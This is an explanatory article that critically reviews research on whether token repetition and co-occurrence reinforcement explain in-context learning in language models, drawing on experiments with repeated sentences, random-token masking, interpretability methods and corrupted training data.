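# Token repetition as an explanation of in-context learning

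## What is in-context learning, and what does the repetition account claim?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a user can paste in four reviews labeled good or bad, followed by a fifth with no label, and the model will usually supply the missing label. In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained specifically to learn from examples. Researchers have disagreed since then about how the ability works.

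Language models tend to repeat themselves, which looks like a fault. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a text, a model gives it a high probability of appearing again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024), Yan, Xu and colleagues argued that the same tendency also works between single words and symbols, and that this is how a model picks up the pattern of its examples. They call the tendency reinforcement, meaning a rise in probability within one prompt. It is unrelated to reinforcement learning, which is a way of training models.

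### The parts of a few-shot prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run depends only on the model's fixed weights and the text so far, so anything the model "learns" from examples in the prompt must appear as a change in these probabilities.

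In few-shot prompting, the user writes several demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task, and then a query without an answer. Researchers usually measure in-context learning by few-shot accuracy, the share of these queries that the model answers correctly. Here is a sentiment prompt of the kind Yan and colleagues used, where "True" means that the sentence is positive. The query sentence is theirs, but the two demonstrations are made up for illustration. The prompt runs left to right, row by row.

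| | Input formatting | Input | Output formatting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Input: | Profit doubled in the third quarter. | Answer: | True |
| Demonstration 2 | Input: | The company will cut 200 jobs. | Answer: | False |
| Query | Input: | Circulation revenue has decreased by 5% in Finland. | Answer: | ? |

Yan and colleagues split every demonstration into these four parts. They write $F_I$ and $F_O$ for the input and output formatting, $x_k$ for the $k$-th input and $y_k$ for its answer. With $K$ demonstrations and a query $x$, the probability that the model $M$ gives to an answer $y$ is

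$$P(y \mid x, K) = M(y \mid F_I, x_1, F_O, y_1, \ldots, F_I, x_K, F_O, y_K, F_I, x, F_O).$$

If every slot, including the query's, held the same $x_1$ and $y_1$, the prompt would repeat one sentence over and over. A real few-shot prompt repeats less exactly. The formatting tokens recur in every demonstration, while the inputs change and the answers vary within a short list. In a balanced prompt with eight demonstrations and two possible answers, the label token "True" follows "Answer:" four times. Multiple-choice demonstrations repeat more of their text, since the option names ("A.", "B." and so on) also stay the same while the questions and the contents of the options vary.

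LLaMA-65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, handled an ordinary sentiment prompt correctly. When the demonstrations repeatedly paired "Answer:" with "True", it answered "True" about the Finnish circulation revenue despite the word "decreased" in the input. This is a single case, and Yan and colleagues say only that the repeated pattern is the likely cause.

An earlier result had already suggested that surface features of the prompt were important. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, demonstrations with randomly chosen labels. Performance mostly fell by no more than five percentage points. The range of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the format of pairing each input with a label all mattered more than whether the labels were correct. There were exceptions, such as GPT-J,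 an open model from 2021, which lost nearly 10% on classification tasks when every label was wrong. But if correct labels contribute so little, something simpler must explain much of the benefit of demonstrations, and recurring tokens are an obvious candidate.

### Looking inside the model

The models at issue are all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long vector of numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

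$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the last token, $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (a block that processes each position separately), and each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head. After the last layer, the model converts $h$ into next-token probabilities.

Attention heads matter most for the repetition account, because nothing else in a transformer carries information from one position to another. At each position, a head scores only that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An earlier "Answer: True" in a prompt can therefore affect what the model predicts after the final "Answer:" only through attention heads. Heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher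 can remove one and leave the others running. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all.

Ablation is the crudest way to find out what a head does. The researcher replaces the head's output with zero or with its average over a dataset, then checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside the model. They also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the pair. Ablating the head leaves the neuron with only "Peace", so the completion fails.

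Some real models contain backup heads that take over when the main head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after ablation can therefore understate what a head normally does.

Attention knockout is more selective. It blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier positions by setting the score for each such pair to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and leaves the rest of the head working. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name across a band of middle and upper layers. This reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60% in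 GPT-2 and GPT-J, each tested on about 1,200 sentences. Information about the subject evidently reaches the last position in those layers.

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, rather than removing it. An activation is any vector the model computes during a run. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then uses it to replace the activation at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the model now predicts "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information to change the answer.

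Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a place, so patching would miss a component that handled either of those facts. Copying an activation from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

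### Three claims of rising strength

The argument of Yan and colleagues contains three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

The most modest claim is only about probability. When two tokens have appeared together in the context, the first makes the second more probable, and the effect grows with the number of co-occurrences. This effect, called token co-occurrence reinforcement, extends the self-reinforcement effect, in which each repetition of a sentence makes the next repetition more probable. To study reinforcement between tokens, Yan and colleagues kept a few tokens of a sentence and replaced the others at random, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". The link from "is" to "red" is called successive reinforcement because the two tokens are adjacent, while the link from "Apple" to "red" is called distant reinforcement because other tokens separate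 them. Co-occurrence reinforcement appeared in every LLaMA model they tried and in every size of OPT, an older model family from Meta.

A stronger claim is that reinforcement explains why models keep to the format of the demonstrations and to the permitted answers. In a multiple-choice prompt, every "Answer:" in the demonstrations is followed by A, B, C or D, so one of those letters becomes the likely next token and a conversational remark about the question becomes unlikely. The same reasoning applies to a stock phrase such as "Let's think step by step" when every demonstration contains it. In the multiple-choice case, reinforcement would lead the model to produce one of the four letters but would not by itself identify the correct one.

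In their boldest claim, Yan and colleagues propose seeing in-context learning as a whole "as a combination of connection of tokens". In the traditional picture, the model instead works out a mapping from inputs to answers. They illustrate the idea with letters standing for tokens. Suppose the demonstrations are A B C D, A b C D and a B C D, and the query is A b C. A has occurred with D twice, b once and C three times, so every token in the query is connected to D.

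Now suppose the demonstrations are A B C D, A b C E and a B C F, with the same query. The connections conflict. C has occurred once with each of D, E and F; A has occurred with D and E; and b has occurred only with E. E therefore has the most connections, with three against two for D and one for F. But Yan and colleagues say only that connections compete and differ in strength, and they give no rule for determining which one wins.

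The main experiments on co-occurrence use strings of random tokens, with no task to perform. They show that co-occurrence raises probabilities, but they cannot measure how much of a model's performance on a real task this effect explains. They therefore do not establish that in-context learning consists of such connections. In the Finnish newspaper example, "decreased" appears in neither demonstration in the table, so co-occurrences within the prompt cannot connect it to "False". The model must have learned in training that falling revenue is bad news.

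Yan and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that "hopefully" several of the connections add up to sentiment analysis, and they list as a limitation that their experiments cover only repeating surface patterns. A defender could extend the account to include connections between meanings, such as one linking "decreased" to "cut". That may be right, but it is a different hypothesis, and experiments that count shared tokens do not test it.

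### Rival explanations

Other researchers explain in-context learning by the task rather than the tokens. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that the model infers which task the examples share. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers that the task is to give nationalities and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They proved that such inference succeeds for an idealised kind of training text, and small models trained on synthetic text of that kind showed in-context learning. Large models may not fit the theory, since *AutoElicit* (2024) reports work in which they violated a mathematical property that Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

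Another proposal is that the model in effect trains a smaller model on the demonstrations as it reads them. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on a linear regression problem. They also showed that small transformers trained on such problems learn to behave this way. They expect the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Yan and colleagues see a similarity between this proposal and their own account, in which reinforcement also builds up step by step across the demonstrations.

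A pure token account conflicts most directly with the view that the model compresses the demonstrations into an internal representation of the task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) use the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model completes with "Yellow", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. They took a vector from the last arrow of such prompts and patched it into runs with no demonstrations. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while runs with neither demonstrations nor vector reached only 10 to 20%. Todd and colleagues traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads, though *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) still describes which activations are task vectors as somewhat controversial. The patched runs contain no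 repeated examples, so reinforcement cannot produce the answer at that stage. It could still help build the vector, and Hendel and colleagues leave open how the model does that.

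## How much does repetition raise a token's probability?

A language model that always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding) often gets stuck repeating one sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a model continue a short passage about a crater. After a sentence about the crater's age, it wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. People rarely write like this. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles the model had trained on, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the sentence before them.

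Loops are hard to study in text that a model writes freely, because they don't always occur, and when they do, stray symbols and small changes often appear between copies. Xu and colleagues therefore made their own loops by writing a sentence out 100 times. They fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With "I love oranges.", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

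### Three measures for repeated sentences

Suppose a sentence has $L$ tokens. Let $p_l^{(n)}$ be the probability that the model gives to the $l$-th token when $n$ full copies of the sentence come before the current one. Xu and colleagues defined three measures, and averaged each of them over many sentences:

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l^{(n)}$$

$$\mathrm{IP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left[p_l^{(n)} > p_l^{(0)}\right]$$

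$$\mathrm{WR}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left[p_l^{(n)} > p_l^{(0)} \text{ and token } l \text{ is the most probable token}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. TP is the average token probability. IP, the rate of increased token probability, is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy. WR, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy and also rank above every other token, so greedy decoding would choose them. Here is a small example with made-up probabilities.

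| | I | love | oranges | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the first copy | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Probability in the second copy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Most probable token in the second copy? | no | yes | yes | no |

The average token probability rises from 0.1325 to 0.425. Three of the four tokens become more probable, so the rate of increase is 75%. Two of these, "love" and "oranges", also rank first, so the winner rate is 50%. The rate of increase counts the small gain for "I" the same as the much larger gain for "oranges", so the other two measures are needed as well.

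The experiments tested a model with 750 million parameters on 1,000 sentences each from Wikitext-103, BookCorpus (a collection of books) and random draws of words from the model's vocabulary. In all three sets, one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off, a pattern called the self-reinforcement effect.

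By the fiftieth copy of a sentence, any reader would expect the repetition to continue, so a high probability there is just good prediction. The rise after one copy is more surprising, because people rarely repeat whole sentences. But the model predicts most tokens in the second copy after the repetition has begun. For example, when it predicts "oranges", it has already seen "I love" a second time. Only the first token's probability shows whether the model would begin a repetition rather than continue one.

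Sentences that were more probable to start with also gained more probability from repetition. Xu and colleagues split their Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the groups that started higher ended higher. This helps explain why greedy decoding gets stuck repeating sentences, since it produces highly probable sentences and repetition raises their probability most.

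Extra training can also change the effect. After training that penalised repeated sentences, the same measures fell rapidly as the copies accumulated.

In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) looked for self-reinforcement in text that GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote itself, which is less artificial than text repeated by hand. They counted the tokens that recurred with a higher probability than at their previous occurrence. These made up 44.12% of the text generated with greedy decoding. They made up 17.62% under top-p sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability (here 95%). For runs of four tokens, the figures were 37.82% under greedy decoding and 1.71% under top-p sampling.

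These percentages are shares of all generated tokens, so they depend on both how often the text repeats and how much probability each repeat gains. Greedy decoding produces more repeats, so its percentage would be higher even if each repeat gained no more than it does under sampling. The result does show that self-reinforcement occurs when no one has put copies in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that it occurs in larger models, but said this still needed testing.

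### Larger models, and a disagreement about random sentences

Yan and colleagues ran that test at about the same time on seven sizes of OPT (2022), from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and four sizes of LLaMA (2023), from 7 to 65 billion. Ten repetitions greatly raised the average probability of a sentence in every model.

The simplest example is the sentence "Answer is A". In LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 after enough repetitions of the sentence. This is close to what happens in a few-shot prompt, where "Answer is" corresponds to the formatting tokens and "A" to the label token. There is no question for "A" to answer, so the whole increase comes from repetition.

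The two groups disagree about random sentences. Xu and colleagues found that repetition raised the probability of random word strings less than that of ordinary sentences. Yan and colleagues found that it raised the probability of random strings from near 0 to near 1. Yan and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the size of the models and their training sets. They say the earlier model had 150 million parameters, though the paper by Xu and colleagues gives 750 million. The gap in training data is much larger, since that model was trained on about a hundred million words and the biggest recent ones on trillions of tokens.

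Model size looks like the weaker explanation, because the smallest OPT model has only 125 million parameters and Yan and colleagues report strong self-reinforcement at every size they tried. Training data is a more plausible explanation, and so is vocabulary, which neither paper discusses. The model of Xu and colleagues used whole words as tokens, and one of their random sentences contains "Benzedrine", "Magruder" and "compressus". Such words will appear only a few times in a training set of a hundred million words. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, many of them pieces of words that appear in all sorts of text. A model may be worse at copying tokens that were rare in its training data. But the two experiments differ in model, data and vocabulary, so we can't tell from them which of these matters.

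### Keeping a few tokens and replacing the rest

To get closer to a real few-shot prompt, in which the inputs change, Yan and colleagues repeated only part of each sentence:

1. Draw a sentence of five to ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary.
2. Choose a few positions at random, from one to four, and keep the tokens there.
3. Write the sentence out 20 times. In each copy, replace every other token with a new random one.
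4. Put a random prefix in front, run the model, and record the probability of the kept tokens in each copy.
5. Do this for 1,000 sentences and average the results.

In symbols, each token $w_i$ has a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 if the token stays and 0 if it changes. Every copy applies the rule

$$R(w_i, m_i) = \begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } m_i = 1 \\ \text{a new random token} & \text{if } m_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

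In the "Apple there is red" example, the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1), so only the second word changes. Real trials use random tokens, but English words make the pattern easier to see. The bottom row of the table is the original example, and the other two rows are made up to show what happens when only two tokens stay the same.

| Tokens kept | Three copies | What can make "red" more probable |
|---|---|---|
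| is, red | Apple there is red / Window logo is red / Seven juice is red | "is", directly before it |
| Apple, red | Apple there was red / Apple logo under red / Apple juice nine red | "Apple", three tokens earlier |
| Apple, is, red | Apple there is red / Apple logo is red / Apple juice is red | Both |

Suppose a fourth copy in the bottom row begins "Apple pie is". The word "pie" is new, so it has never come before "red". But in each of the three earlier copies, "Apple" came three tokens before "red" and "is" came directly before it. If co-occurrence matters, "red" should be much more probable now than in the first copy.

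With two kept tokens, the probability rose steadily with the number of times they had appeared together. The effect was stronger with four kept tokens, which Yan and colleagues attributed to each token gaining a link from every kept token before it. Four kept tokens form six such pairs, compared with one pair for two tokens.

When the two tokens were adjacent (successive reinforcement), several repetitions raised the probability from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated them (distant reinforcement), it rose from about 0 to 0.2, and the number of tokens in between made little difference. Even 0.2 is far above the roughly 0.00003 each token would get if a model chose uniformly at random from LLaMA's 32,000 tokens.

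The figure of 0.2 may overstate the strength of a link, because a single kept token also became more probable over the copies, with no partner. Some of the rise for "red" could therefore come from "red" itself recurring in every copy. That contribution would be the same at every distance, which matches what the experiment found. The extra rise for adjacent pairs is better evidence of a link, because adjacent and separated tokens recur equally often and differ only in their arrangement. Measuring distant reinforcement properly would require subtracting the rise for a token kept on its own from the rise for a separated pair, but Yan and colleagues do not report that difference.

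### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Larger LLaMA models showed more reinforcement in all of these experiments, and the increase was largest for separated tokens. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at following complex patterns in demonstrations. Their interpretation fits the results, although strings of random tokens are very different from a complex task. Beyond LLaMA and OPT, the effect appeared with varying strength in GPT-J (2021), Mistral 7B (2023) and three sizes of LLaMA-2 (2023), up to 70 billion parameters.

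Tokens in longer repeated phrases had a higher average probability than tokens in shorter ones. In this version of the experiment, the kept tokens formed an unbroken phrase at the end of each copy, much as "Answer: D" ends a demonstration, and everything before them was random. Each repeated token seems to raise the probability of the ones after it, so a label that follows several fixed formatting tokens should gain more than a label that follows one.

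The probability also depended on the source of the sentences. With four tokens kept, it reached about 0.8 for sentences from BookCorpus but only about 0.5 for sentences from Wikitext-103. Tokens in real sentences are more likely than random ones to have appeared together in training, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the relationship between tokens affects reinforcement. Even if so, this doesn't explain why the two collections differ. Sentence length might explain the difference. The sample sentence from BookCorpus is "'A little,' he admitted", and the one from Wikitext-103 is "The Bintulu Government Secondary School was built in 1964." Four kept tokens make up most of the first sentence and a much smaller part of the second.

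They also found that a pair of identical tokens formed a stronger connection than a pair of different tokens with similar embeddings (the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing). They do not explain the difference.

All these results are averages, which could hide many pairs that gain nothing, so Yan and colleagues also checked how often a pair ended up more probable than it began. After several repetitions, the share was close to 100% for random, book and Wikipedia sentences alike. The effect is therefore common, but even a tiny gain counts as an increase here, so its size has to be judged from the average probabilities.

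### What random tokens can and cannot show

Using random tokens rules out grammar and general knowledge as explanations, either of which might help make "red" more probable after "is" in an English sentence. Two random tokens have no such connection, and the probability that one follows the other starts close to zero. Any increase must come from the prompt, so these experiments are good evidence that co-occurrence alone can make a token more probable.

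Experiments with random tokens are much weaker evidence about how large the effect is in an ordinary prompt. In a string of random tokens, the model can predict only the repeated ones, so they have almost no competition. In ordinary text, grammar and meaning favour other continuations. An effect that gives a repeated token a probability of 0.4 among random tokens might raise a label's probability far less when the sentence before "Answer:" points clearly to another label.

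The spacing of repeated tokens is also unusually regular. Because each replacement swaps one token for one token, every copy of a given sentence has the same length, and a kept token always returns after the same number of steps. The inputs in a few-shot prompt, by contrast, vary in length. We can't tell from the random experiments how much of the rise depends on this regular spacing.

Random strings may understate how strongly a model reinforces formatting tokens such as "Answer" and the colon, even if weak competition makes the overall effect look larger than it would be in a real prompt. Formatting tokens are very common, but Yan and colleagues drew their random tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, so rare tokens appeared as often as common ones. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that Pythia models of every size tested were better at repeating patterns of common tokens than patterns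 of rare ones, and that LLaMA models did the same. The study estimated how common a token was from its number in the vocabulary, since the usual method of building a vocabulary adds frequent character sequences first.

### Newer tests

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise for repeated sentences. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied Pythia models (2023) with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. The text became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then built new prompts that contained only the repeated passage, shown twice. The models wrote the same text in both settings.

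The probability of the repeated text rose from cycle to cycle in both settings. It started much lower in the prompts built from two copies and then climbed steeply, while in the natural loops it was high from the beginning. Part of this gap comes from how Mahaut and Franzon chose the passages. The model had already picked these sentences as the most probable continuation of the original text, so they were bound to be likely in that setting. Still, the same words can have quite different probabilities after the same number of copies, so the number of repetitions isn't enough to predict the size of the effect. The model also used partly different attention heads in the two settings.

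Newer models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes loops in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The next-token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become more and more concentrated as the text repeats. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also finds self-reinforcing loops in reasoning models, of both statements and numbers. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some weights removed, repeating one sentence about a cemetery quickly raised the probabilities of its tokens to their maximum.

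*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeating a word affects what a speech model says next. Full-duplex models listen and talk at the same time, and everything they say becomes part of their context. The researchers took 20 conversations for each of two models, Moshi (2024) and PersonaPlex (2026), and stopped each one at least 30 seconds before the model would have begun to repeat itself. They forced the model to say "purple", a word that had not come up in the previous two minutes, up to 32 times. Then they let it speak freely for 20 seconds and measured what share of its words were "purple".

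Without the forced words, neither model said "purple". In PersonaPlex, the share rose sharply over the first four insertions and reached 28.4% after 32. In Moshi it also rose but stayed below 10%. This is good evidence that the repetition caused the increase, because the researchers chose the word and controlled the number of insertions.

The percentages are not directly comparable with the probabilities from the text experiments. Each time the model generates "purple" unprompted, it adds another copy to its context, so the measured share partly reflects feedback from its own output. All 40 conversations also later ended in repetition, and more stable conversations might have shown a smaller effect.

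The most important limit, found in a test on text, is that extra copies can eventually lower a word's probability. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the block of copies, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies in all three models tested, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B (2024). At the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", extra copies raised the probability at first and then lowered it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability there fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after 30.

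Wang reports this later decline in all 13 models of the second test, but the main statistic overstates the evidence. It subtracts each word's probability at 30 copies from its highest probability at any number of copies from 1 to 30. This difference can never be negative, so a positive average was almost guaranteed. The average curves are better evidence. They peaked before 30 copies in every model except SmolLM2-1.7B, whose curve was still rising at 30. The decline was sometimes small, as in OLMo-2-1B, where the average probability fell from 0.039 to 0.033.

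The decline had no simple relationship to model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was largest at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and smallest at 0.5 billion. Larger LLaMA models reinforce pairs more strongly, but that finding is compatible with this one because the two experiments measure different things. Still, the Qwen2.5 result is a reason not to assume that every effect of repetition grows with scale.

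Repetition still made the word far more probable. In four models that Wang examined more closely, its average probability after 30 copies was between 0.042 and 0.260, compared with less than 0.001 with no copies or with random words in their place. When words of related meaning replaced the copies, the probability was 0.012 to 0.031. This gives a little support to an account based on connections between meanings, but exact copies raised the probability more.

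These results don't directly refute token co-occurrence reinforcement. In Wang's new sentence, the word just before the gap is "is", which has never appeared next to the repeated word. In a few-shot prompt, by contrast, "Answer:" precedes the label in every demonstration and the gap in the query. Wang's result counts against the simpler idea that more copies of a token always make it more probable at any later position. A closer test would keep a pair of tokens together in ordinary sentences of varying length, and neither Wang nor Mahaut and Franzon ran one.

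## Why does training make models favour repeated tokens?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a vast amount of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. This pushes the model to learn regularities that improve its predictions, and one of the simplest is that writers reuse words. Few articles mention craters, but one that does will probably mention them again.

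Yan and colleagues measured this tendency in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, which they divided into windows of 1,024 tokens. They estimated the probability that a token comes next when it has already occurred $n$ times in the window. In slightly simplified notation,

$$P_n = \mathbb{E}_{w \in V}\left[P\left(w_i = w \mid w \text{ occurs } n \text{ times before position } i\right)\right],$$

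where $V$ is the vocabulary and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its tokens. The more often a token had occurred, the more likely it was to occur again.

Suppose there are 100 articles of 1,000 words each. Article A has "crater" as every hundredth word. Article B has it only once, as its hundredth word, and the other 98 articles never use it.

| Earlier occurrences of "crater" | Positions with that many | Positions filled by "crater" | Probability |
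|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98,200 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

After "crater" has appeared twice, it is nearly 500 times as likely as it was before it first appeared. Article A uses the word at the same rate throughout, so the probability rises only because each occurrence makes it more likely that the article is about craters.

A model that raises the probability of words it has already seen will lower its loss, whatever makes those words recur. But the reason they recur matters when choosing between explanations. Working out the topic from the words so far is the kind of inference that the Bayesian account of in-context learning describes, so the Wikipedia count fits that account as well as it fits token reinforcement. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a similar but more general argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*: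 a model trained on text from a mixture of sources has to adapt to its context to predict well. By in-context learning they mean a loss that falls as the context grows, which is a much weaker condition than performing a task from demonstrations.

The count also covers only single tokens, while co-occurrence reinforcement is about pairs. Yan and colleagues infer that models extend the pattern to phrases and distant tokens. Common words reach high counts far more often than rare ones, so the averages at high $n$ may mostly describe words such as "the".

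An earlier occurrence helps a model predict some repeated words more than others. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted 300 cases of repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text by their purpose. Almost half were grammatical, about a quarter concerned the topic, and about a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they blocked a GPT-2 model from attending to the earlier occurrence, the probability of topic words fell noticeably, while the other two kinds hardly changed. The model has already learned "pair of" in training, so it can predict the phrase without the earlier occurrence. A link from "Answer:" to "D" is more like a topic word, because the model can get it only from the prompt.

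### Hiding the repeated tokens

To test whether repetition helps during training, Yan and colleagues trained small models with LLaMA's design and 267 million parameters. Each training text had 1,024 Wikipedia tokens. The first 768 served as a prompt, and the model learned to predict the remaining 256. They compared three versions:

- The model saw the whole prompt.
- They hid the prompt tokens that appeared again in the last 256.
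- They hid the same number of prompt tokens, chosen at random.

Hiding the recurring tokens gave the highest final loss. The random version serves as a control, since hiding any token removes some information. The test may even understate the value of repetition, because when every recurring token is hidden, the model can learn that the tokens it still sees will not come up again, which is a useful clue.

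However, hiding "crater" removes the article's topic as well as a word to copy, and the test can't separate the effects of the two. It also shows only that repetition helps predict Wikipedia text. Yan and colleagues did not test these models on few-shot tasks, so we don't know whether the models that saw fewer repeats were worse at learning from demonstrations.

Answering that question requires changing how a model is trained and then testing it on tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) leaves copyable tokens out of the loss, and *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) corrupts patterns in the training text.

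### Templates filled with different words

A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same window that follow a common template. For example, one article about infant mortality contains "among Palestine" and later "in Gaza". The phrases share no words, but each is a preposition followed by a place in the same region. Chen and colleagues suggest that such pairs work like naturally occurring demonstrations.

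Searching for matching words would miss these pairs, so they used training itself as the detector:

1. Take a trained model (the smallest GPT-2) and record the probability it gives to the last token of the later phrase, here "Gaza" after "in".
2. Train the model for one small step on the earlier phrase, "among Palestine".
3. Record the probability of "Gaza" again. If it has risen, practice on one phrase helped with the other.

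Let $x$ be the last token of the later phrase and $c$ the words that lead up to it. The strength of the pair compares the model's probability for $x$ after the training step with its probability before the step:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(x \mid c)}.$$

If the probability of "Gaza" rose from 0.010 to 0.012, for instance, the strength would be $\log 1.2$, or about 0.18. Testing every pair separately would take too long, so they trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. The resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with those from separate steps. The phrases in a detected pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

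They then took the highest-scoring pairs (from 5% to 20% of them, in four versions) and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one. They continued training four GPT-2 models (2019), with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on this damaged text. Finally, they tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for two of the models, in percentage points above random guessing.

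| Tokens replaced in the training text | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Random tokens | 34.9 | 42.6 |
| Tokens that depend on distant context, sparing parallel structures | 28.1 | 37.6 |
| Parallel structures, sparing exact repetitions | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| All kinds of parallel structure | 16.7 | 24.3 |

Across the four models, damaging parallel structures of all kinds in the training text cut accuracy by 51.1% on average, while damaging random tokens cut it by 1.5%. Damaging parallel structures weakened the models' ability to pick up a task from a prompt, but they kept the underlying skills. After fine-tuning (further training) on 128 examples of each task, they did about as well as the models trained on randomly damaged text.

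An exact repetition is also a parallel structure, in which the same words fill the template twice. When Chen and colleagues left these repetitions intact and damaged only other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 37.9%. They conclude that parallel structures matter more than repetition, and attribute this to the variety of those structures. They include synonyms, text formats, grammatical patterns and facts about the world, so they give a model practice at many tasks that copying can't solve, such as telling synonyms from antonyms.

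But they never damaged exact repetitions alone, so their results don't show the size of that loss. The gap between 51.1% and 37.9% doesn't measure it either, because both versions damaged the same share of pairs, and the one that spared repetitions damaged weaker parallel structures instead.

These results are hard to explain if models acquire in-context learning from exact token repeats, because keeping those repeats in the training text should have preserved it. Yet accuracy on the copying task, the most striking case, fell by 81.8%.

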